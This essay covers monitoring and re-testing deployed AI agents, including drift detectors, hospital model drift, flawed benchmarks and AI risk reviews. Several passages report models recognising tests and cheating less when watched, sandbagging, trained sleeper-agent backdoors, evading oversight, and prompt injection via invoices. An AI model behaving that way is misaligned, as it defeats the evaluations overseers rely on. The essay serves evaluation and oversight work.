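An insurer that can't check many decisions may monitor everything it records. If it runs 100 tests a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about one false alarm a day. It could reduce this to about one every 100 days by lowering the chance for each test to 0.01%, but the tests would miss more small changes.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may check them many times within one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per check has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks, and 64% in twenty. If each alarm stops the task, this monitor would interrupt most harmless tasks that involve twenty checks.

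An operator also needs enough harmless cases to choose the threshold. If it sets the threshold at the highest score among them, it needs 59 independent cases to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed the threshold, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. Gao had only 23 independent cases in one of his tests, on agents that use a web browser, so he set no threshold.

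Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activity as it runs. One was designed to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.92, so it usually scored harmful attempts higher than harmless ones. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% with thresholds meant to allow 10%.

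The test used one small model and few harmful cases. Monitors did better on two simpler tasks, detecting 64% and 72% of the relevant cases at the 5% setting. Still, an operator who knows only a monitor's AUC can't tell how many faults the monitor will find or how often it will interrupt normal work.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are a good place to study drift because the right answer often becomes known later, such as whether a patient returned to hospital. An often-cited study by Vela and colleagues found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for pathologists, warns against treating this figure as the share of real tools that will get worse.

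*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of one tool in use. The tool estimates each US veteran's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and staff use it to identify the 10% at highest risk. The study compared the tool's predictions from 2016 to 2020 with what happened afterwards, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans.

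The study found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. Over the whole study period, which included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. This meant about 18,000 more false positives. The tool's overall accuracy was still 89.9% at both the start and end of the period, because a rise in the number of people correctly left unflagged offset the fall in the number correctly flagged.

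Much of this looks like a change in outcome shares, because the share of all veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The tool still flagged 10% of veterans and still found about 48% of those who had a bad outcome. Its ability to rank patients was the same, but a smaller share of the veterans it flagged had a bad outcome. The fall in outcomes alone would have reduced that share to about 14.5%. This would also explain why Kolla and colleagues couldn't reduce the drift by retraining the tool without the inputs that had shifted most, even though an alarm about those inputs would have been correct.

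The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a model has got worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data to emergency patients from the next six years. Its AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. If the model doubled every patient's estimated risk, the ranking would stay the same, but the hospital would prepare twice as many beds.

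Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Hospitals knew about the pandemic without a drift detector, but they needed measurements to find out how it had affected their models. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic from a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kolla and colleagues report that this tool produced more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care.

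### Separating harmful drift from harmless drift

Researchers have tried to build detectors that react only to harmful drift, without anyone checking the model's answers. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, explains why this is hard. Drift reduces accuracy only if it moves cases into areas where the model makes mistakes, and the inputs alone can't show where those areas are. For example, extra hail claims matter if the agent is bad at handling them, but counting the claims doesn't show how well the agent handles them.

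The paper's main detector raised alarms on four datasets where the drift was harmless. When an alarm also required a drop in the model's confidence, the average share of harmless shifts that set off no alarm rose from 50% to 83%. This extra condition can only remove alarms, so it may also remove useful ones. It wouldn't help with the court ruling, since the agent is as confident in its outdated refusals as it was when they were correct.

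*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a detector that is mathematically guaranteed to flag harmful changes and resist flagging harmless ones, under certain assumptions about the drift and the right answers. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a method that uses only the inputs and the agent's decisions cannot detect that a court ruling has changed the right answers if the inputs and decisions stay the same.

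*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in the model's average loss over its loss in normal conditions. Its test runs continuously and is designed to detect such a rise quickly while limiting false alarms. This is closer to what the insurer wants, but the insurer still has to decide how large a rise is excessive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) adds that recent methods of this kind don't connect an alarm to any procedure for responding.

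### Programs that fail without an alarm

AI agents can now write programs that do a task without calling a model at each step, along with checks that warn the agents if something goes wrong. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well this works. They had agents improve programs for five tasks, including playing the submarine game Seaquest, managing computer servers, and compiling a daily report from several apps. The agents also wrote checks on the conditions their programs relied on.

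The researchers then changed the environment in ways the agents hadn't seen and let the programs run unattended. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance. The results below are for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A needless alarm is one raised when the environment had changed but the program still worked.

| Detector | Submarine game | Servers | App reports |
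|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own checks | 52% of failures missed, 23% needless alarms | 64% missed, 13% needless | 89% missed, 0% needless |
| Alarm if successes fall below half the normal number | 7% missed, 11% needless | 8% missed, 0% needless | Not possible |
| General monitor that learned normal ranges from 20 runs | 5% missed, 69% needless | 0% missed, 52% needless | 61% missed, 40% needless |

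The general monitor detected nearly every failure in the submarine game, but it also flagged most harmless changes. A simple rule based on success did much better overall, but it couldn't be used for the app reports because a program couldn't check whether its report was correct. The claims agent has the same problem. Standard drift detectors didn't solve it either. In the submarine game, a CUSUM detector on the program's progress missed 67% of failures.

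A correct check can miss a complete failure. In one example, a program playing the game Seaquest tried to rescue divers, and its check tested whether the number of divers on board rose when the submarine reached one. In a changed version of the game, the divers swam away. The submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero without triggering an alarm.

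Counting how often each check applied, as well as how often it failed, would have helped. Cao and colleagues learned the normal range for how often each check failed, but still missed 61% of the failures in the submarine game. They missed only 15% when they also included how often each check passed.

The insurer could use the same idea to find the duplicate payments. Before the model changed, the agent refused about 40 duplicate claims a month, or nine a week. Afterwards, it refused almost none. The drop barely changes the total of 2,000 refusals a month, but at the old rate, a week with no refused duplicates would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 weeks. The insurer would have to record the reason for each refusal, which takes much less work than checking 43,000 decisions.

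Codex could usually repair the failures that its own checks had missed. When the researchers called it without saying what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 of them in the submarine game and all 92 in the other two tasks. In simulated ten-day deployments of the game, programs that failed early and never got help achieved 35% of their normal results. They achieved 46% when their own checks triggered the calls to Codex, and 81% when the general monitor did. Using a perfect repairer instead of Codex with the programs' own checks raised the 46% by only one percentage point.

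Most of the original instructions didn't mention that the checks were supposed to call the agent back. When the researchers added a paragraph explaining that nothing else would call it back, the share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in the game and from 95% to zero in the app reports. Three models with public weights still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the app reports after receiving a similar paragraph. For the reports, Codex's new checks compared several independent ways of finding the same information. The insurer could similarly compare the agent's payments with its own accounts.

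Asking Codex for more monitoring was less successful. When the researchers told it to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged games.

GLM-5.2, a language model that had written none of the programs, was also tested as the trigger in the server task. It read summaries of ten normal days, then a summary of each new day, and judged whether the service had changed. In 57% of the failing deployments, it reported a change before one had occurred. The programs achieved 55% of their normal results when GLM-5.2 triggered repairs, compared with 83% when the general monitor did.

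This is evidence against just one inexpensive setup, GLM-5.2 without extended reasoning. Codex did far better when it could analyse the recordings afterwards with its own code. It recognised the change in all 120 recordings of failing submarine games, reported no change in the 80 unchanged recordings, and wrongly judged the program to be failing in 9% of the recordings with harmless changes.

The server task also gives a direct comparison with a schedule. A single repair on day five preserved 75% of normal results if the change came just before day four, but only 54% if it came just before day six. However, these were large, artificial failures in simulated tasks. In the submarine game, five of the changes caused 187 of the 295 failures. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether drift detection can find a fault that affects one insurance claim in 500.

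### Drift during a long task

An agent can also drift within a single piece of work. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes *state drift*, in which an agent acts on an old version of a fact even though it has the current one. For example, a claimant might correct the date of a burst pipe, and the claims agent might record the correction but still apply the policy in force on the original date. Better search wouldn't help, because the agent already has the right information.

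Agents on long tasks don't necessarily fail gradually. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, discusses Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model fell into a loop of bad decisions, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly linked to how full the model's context was, so the insurer couldn't prevent them just by limiting session length.

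A monthly average can easily hide a breakdown like this. If the claims agent mishandles 50 claims in a row, its monthly error rate rises by only 0.25 percentage points. A random check of 200 of the month's claims would include, on average, only 0.5 of those 50. An alarm for repeated tool calls or several similar refusals in quick succession would have a better chance of catching the breakdown.

The survey also warns that agents may lose safety instructions when software shortens their context to save space. An instruction that hasn't mattered for weeks can be dropped because it looks irrelevant to the task. If the claims agent lost the rule against sending one customer's file to another, its behaviour would look normal until somebody asked for another customer's file.

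### Drift through memory

Notes that an agent keeps between tasks can change its behaviour for much longer. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared how agents used their tools after retrieving biased memories and after retrieving neutral ones. The neutral memories served as a control, because having any memories might change an agent's behaviour. Biased memories led to worse tool settings in every model and memory system tested, even when they were a small fraction of the memories retrieved.

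*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a memory might become biased. Each time the agent summarises its notes, it may make a mild preference sound stronger. In the claims agent's memory, "ask for photographs where possible" could become "ask for photographs" and eventually "refuse claims without photographs". The paper illustrates this process but doesn't measure how often it happens. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a related explanation, in which an agent's earlier outputs become its later inputs and small errors build on one another.

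*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests detecting such changes by measuring how far the current memory has moved from a trusted reference. This has the same weakness as the stability index, since extensive rewording may be harmless while the single word "refuse" may not be. The insurer could instead run the same 50 claims through the agent every week, once with its current memory and once with the January memory. If the decisions differ more often than they do between repeated runs with the same memory, someone can read the notes that caused the difference.

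### What practitioners told NIST

The US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025, with more than 200 people from companies, universities and government agencies. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026, with a review of 87 papers. Participants agreed that monitoring was necessary but often didn't know how to do it. They asked how to tell when a model had become stale, whether anyone had established a baseline, and how large a deviation should lead to action.

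Many of their difficulties came from a lack of reliable answers to compare with the system's output. These may arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Automatic surveys don't solve this, because users may ignore them or reply only when unhappy. Some participants also said it was unclear what their organisation would do if it detected an anomaly.

Participants also had no agreed answer on how often to re-evaluate a system, or whether the schedule should depend on events, time or both. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions. Their report records opinions from handwritten or typed notes, so it can't show how common each problem is, and tools have improved since 2025. But the same questions about baselines and missing answers also limit the newer detectors.

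### Harm without drift

A drift alarm is useful only if the measurement that triggers it is connected to the harm. The table shows how some of the insurer's changes would appear in its records.

| Change | What moves in the records | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A hailstorm doubles the number of car claims | The mix of claims and payments changes sharply | None, if the agent handles hail damage well |
| Handlers approve large claims within seconds | Checking time and overrulings fall | The insurer loses a safeguard |
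| The agent stops looking for duplicates | Refusals for duplication fall almost to zero | 40 wrong payments a month |
| A court changes the rule on water damage | Nothing at first | 60 wrongful refusals a month |
| The agent has always undervalued older cars | Nothing | $200,000 a month in underpayments |

The hailstorm is likely to trigger the strongest drift alert. The insurer would be right to check a few hail claims, but it shouldn't need a full re-evaluation every time the weather changes.

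Drift detection can't find the undervalued cars, however good the statistics, because the fault was already present when the insurer recorded the baseline it measures drift against.

Hospitals had a serious problem of this kind with the Epic Sepsis Model, which the software company Epic released in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to NHLBI, a US health research institute, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it sent alerts for 18% of all patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes part of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful for patient care.

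*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the model's first version at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital at the low end could have monitored the model for years without seeing any decline, because the model had never worked well there.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They set each version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The new version was better at every site, but only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged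 from 14 to 37 points out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or receive far more alerts.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

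## When should an unchanged system be tested again?

An unchanged system should be tested again when new evidence casts doubt on earlier results. The Michigan researchers' study of the Epic Sepsis Model gave hospitals less reason to trust the model, although nobody had altered it and no drift detector would have registered anything. An AI agent's approval can also stop looking sound if someone finds a way to get better performance from the model or discovers that a test marked correct answers as wrong.

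### Why a failed attempt proves little

A failed attempt to bring out a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone else may later bring it out with a better prompt, better tools, more working time, or *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning produces an altered copy, but it often needs so little training that most of the ability must already have been in the original.

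In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve developers' policies covered how often to evaluate a model, but only seven covered elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Magic's and Naver's policies had rules about when to test but didn't cover elicitation.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure what testers might be missing. They collected published results for techniques applied after a model's main training, and estimated how much more computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with 5C performs without it, the technique has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 5.

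Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks and required no training, though the longer answers cost about ten times as much to produce. Teaching a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine had a gain above 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, and cost about 0.1% as much as the original training.

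At the ninefold yearly pace in Anthropic's example, a gain of 5 equals about nine months of progress and a gain of 20 about sixteen. However, this comparison overstates the techniques' value, because a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training tends to improve everything. Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They advised keeping a *safety buffer*, so that protective measures start well before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's sixfold margin was such a buffer, and the company dropped it because it couldn't measure the distance.

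### Better harnesses

The evidence is mixed on whether current models need less help than the outdated ones in that survey, though it would be reasonable to expect that they do.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same general office tasks, such as searching the web and reading files, with three harnesses. The first was a simple loop in which the model thinks, acts and looks at the result. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

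The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Still, anyone who had tested Opus 4.7 only with the worst harness would have badly underestimated it. Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their harness, but on the harder tasks the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most.

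*Beyond the Model* (2026) points the other way, since elaborate harnesses helped weaker models much more than stronger ones on a popular set of programming tasks. But strong models still benefit. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six leading models each revised their own harness, with no change to their weights, and gained between 5.6 and 9.2 points on a test of command-line work. Claude Opus 5 started at 84.5%, so even a 5.6-point gain would have removed more than a third of its failures.

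A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model can do something new. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes between a harness making a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do and a harness enabling it to do new ones. When each option gets only one attempt, a better harness can beat stronger measures such as a larger model, but the order can reverse when each gets many attempts.

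How much this distinction matters for safety depends on who is using a model. Suppose the model manages a harmful task in 10% of attempts, and a new harness raises that to 60%. A tester who made one attempt with the old harness probably saw a failure, and would probably see a success with the new one. A criminal who can try twenty times already had an 88% chance of at least one success with the old harness. Most of the danger from that criminal therefore existed before the new harness made it easier to detect.

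When someone publishes a better harness, not every part of an approval needs to be reopened. A large study that Starace cites found that the harness had little effect on measured safety, such as whether models refuse harmful requests, when the question format stayed the same. A better harness is most likely to overturn conclusions about what a model cannot do.

### Longer attempts

More computing time can have a larger effect than any change to the harness. Testers normally stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, both to save money and because extra tokens didn't use to help. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that extra tokens now do help. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about 8% more of the hacking tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly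 the same number of percentage points.

Even at the highest limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. Testers have to attempt many tasks several times each, so they pay far more than someone who needs to succeed only once.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect as a *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the estimate rose from two hours to fourteen. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that would show how far a model can go. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million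 tokens.

An unchanged model can become more dangerous because computing gets cheaper. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack and each attempt costs $60, someone with $60 to spend will probably fail. If the price falls to $6, the same person can make ten attempts and has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

Extra time doesn't always help. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because an agent can check whether its code runs but not whether its medical advice is right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns, however, that a score may stop rising because of a step cap or timeout in the test rather than a real limit. The approval case should record the budget, the harness and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. Without that record, nobody can later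 tell whether a new method goes beyond the old one.

The insurer has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose its staff sent the claims agent 50 forged invoices in January and the agent caught them all. By the rule of three, up to 6% of such forgeries could still succeed. If the true rate is 1%, the staff had a 61% chance of seeing none succeed. A gang that sends 500 has a 99% chance of at least one success, and it can then copy whatever worked.

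### Tests that stop measuring

Sometimes the test itself is at fault, unlike in the cases so far, where the test was sound but the testers didn't push hard enough. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's repair. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had checked all 500 tasks, and developers used it for a year and a half to show how good their models were.

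By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from problems with the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks were materially flawed. In many of them, the hidden tests checked for a detail that the bug report never mentioned. One task's tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

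About 82 of the 500 tasks are therefore impossible or nearly impossible. A model that had never seen the answers and solved everything else would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to the ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had previously estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%.

The models had seen some of the answers, too. When OpenAI used one model to question others about the tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all recited parts of the original repairs, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the total improvement over the six months.

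Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, and unfair grading makes it look worse, so the two errors can partly cancel out and leave a believable score. Which error matters depends on how the approval used the score. Leaked answers are the problem if a company chose the model because it scored well on coding, while unfair grading is the problem if a developer used a low score to argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous.

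In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. It could do this because some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete repairs.

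Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed", and its scores also depend on how evaluators run the test. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits, then retested key models. Their scores improved significantly, so anyone who had relied on the old scores had underestimated those models.

Even a fair test with secret answers can become saturated. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but would have needed harder tasks to find one. AISI couldn't find a limit for GPT-5.5 or Claude Mythos Preview either, because both succeeded nearly every time on its longest hacking tasks, which take a human up to 12 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that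 the abilities that matter for AI research were getting both stronger and harder to measure.

A saturated test usually reflects well on a product but weakens the argument that it is safe. If a model was approved as safe because it failed the hard tasks, that reasoning no longer supports the approval once the model passes them.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can let a model pass even a good test, and developers have begun to measure how often it affects models' behavior. In Anthropic's method, an AI investigator uses tools that partly reveal a model's internal representations, and another model scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means both that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice.

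| Model | Test conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The complaint is a good one, because a model that notices a test and writes a more careful summary could score 6, and so could one that notices a test and decides not to cheat, though only the second is very worrying.

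Experiments on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour have found modest effects and one large one. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 and ran its tests again. According to passages quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's safety report, the model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed. Suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots a suspicious request, in which case it would be just as wary with real criminals. Anthropic also found signs of test recognition in Opus 4.8, with only modest effects on behaviour, and found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

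The large effect comes from an experiment by another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards.) peralice gave agents a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated almost as often with the line (53%) as without it (57%). peralice did the experiment in a couple of days, used one task for the comparison, and calls the work tentative.

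If an effect of that size turned out to be common, it would distort many approvals. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tasks it takes for real work and 7% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 20%, but the rate in real use will be 34%.

A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This could make a dangerous ability look absent. Testers can check for it by fine-tuning the model on a few correct examples. If its score then rises by more than the examples could have taught it, the model probably already had the ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

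Some behaviour stays dormant until a particular condition occurs. The classic demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, especially in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked it could even teach them to recognise the condition more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. But the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the study is poor evidence of how often such behaviour develops by itself.

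A fault can also lie dormant when the model isn't scheming. The Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A test that leaves out the triggering condition will pass no matter how often the operator repeats it. Monitoring can't fully replace testing, because researchers have found that some models can evade parts of the oversight around them.

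If a model may have distinguished its test from real use, the operator can compare its error rates in the two. The insurer's January test used real past claims, but they were all a year old, which could have allowed the model to identify the test. The insurer could check 1,500 of the agent's live decisions and 1,500 test decisions on the same mix of claims. This would give it about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 3% error rate in the test and a 5% error rate in real use.

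### Approvals that rest on inability

The case for approving a system can be that it *can't* do something, that it *won't*, or that someone would stop it in time. Many approvals rely mostly on the first argument, which elicitation can undermine by revealing abilities that earlier tests missed.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In October, METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the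 risk were higher.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If low risk depends on limited ability, and the methods might not reveal that the risk has risen, then growth in ability has to reopen the approval even when every alignment test still looks fine. Waiting for a bad test result would mean relying on methods that the reviewers didn't trust to produce one.

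It isn't easy to notice when ability has grown enough. By November, Anthropic's July models had been in use for months. That month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

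*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what teams had produced with the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that this was still below its higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have been above it and doubts that a series of small increases would warn of a sudden jump. A developer that approves a model because of what it cannot do could at least commit, before the test, to reopening the approval at a specific result, such as 20 days.

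New knowledge sometimes supports an approval. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research, and found the evidence inadequate. Some of that evidence came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests indicated that the model couldn't do the work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. Such an event would be hard to miss, so the lack of reports deserves some weight here.

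Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no test can yet settle whether an AI system poses a risk of loss of control. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on it.

Suppose the insurer had argued in its memo that the claims agent couldn't leak customers' files in bulk because the model failed at any task of more than twenty steps. Someone later publishes instructions that let the same model complete tasks of two hundred steps. A fraudster can paste those instructions into an invoice, so the argument no longer holds, even though the insurer has changed nothing. If the insurer had relied instead on a filter that blocks outgoing files, it would need to test the filter again only if the instructions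 could also help the agent get around it.

### What should reopen an approval

Four kinds of news are specific enough to serve as triggers.

| News | Reasoning it may defeat | First thing to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new elicitation method, or a much larger affordable budget | "The model can't do this" | The tasks that the model failed before, using the new method |
| A published *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's refusals | "The model will refuse" or "the filter will catch it" | The attack and several variations, on a copy of the system |
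| An incident with a similar model | "Models like this don't do that" | The system's own logs, then a reconstruction of the incident |
| A discredited test | Any conclusion that relied on its score | Whether the other evidence is enough; if not, a replacement test |

Incidents elsewhere have already changed at least one official judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company had learned something about its models that it had not learned from its routine assessments.

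A published jailbreak is the most urgent of the four because fraudsters can read about it too. By the earlier estimate, a fault that lasts until the next full review does about $317,000 of harm. If trying an attack on a copy of the claims agent takes $500 of staff time, the check is worth its cost when the attack has more than about a 0.16% chance of working. The insurer should therefore try nearly every attack that could plausibly apply to its agent.

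A discredited test is easier to overlook as a reason to retest. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, nobody had a list of the decisions that had relied on it. An operator can keep its own list by noting which test supports each conclusion in the approval case. Under the EU Code, evidence that an earlier evaluation was misleading can also require a developer to update its report.

### Too much news

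The obvious objection is that researchers publish attacks and new prompting methods every day. An operator that started a full review after each one would have no time for other work and would soon stop taking the reviews seriously.

For each item, the insurer should ask which assumption in the approval case it would defeat if it were true. Most items defeat none. The audit of SWE-bench Verified mattered to companies that buy programming tools, but the claims agent writes no code, and the insurer didn't mention the benchmark in its memo. The April court ruling defeats one assumption, that the policy documents reflect the law, so the insurer should retest the agent on water-damage claims. The ruling doesn't affect the evidence about stolen bicycles.

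Anyone reviewing a reported attack has to consider how it works as well as what its inventor used it for. For example, a jailbreak that extracts chemical recipes matters to an insurer if it works by hiding instructions inside a document, because it casts doubt on the assumption that the insurer's agent ignores instructions in invoices.

If the insurer's engineer sees 100 items a month and spends five minutes on each, sorting them takes only a little over eight hours. If ten of those items could invalidate an assumption, checking them at $500 each costs $60,000 a year, slightly more than one full review.

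The method works only if the assumptions are specific enough for evidence to contradict them. A single incident could disprove "the agent ignores instructions in invoices", but "the agent is reliable" is too vague to disprove. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is a useful example because it divides the argument into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and a supporting claim relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. A reader who hears of a new incident can check which claims it affects.

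Some discoveries affect several claims at once. For example, finding that models recognise tests far more often than anyone thought would weaken both the alignment tests and the evidence about hidden abilities. An operator should then reopen the whole approval rather than revise one claim at a time.

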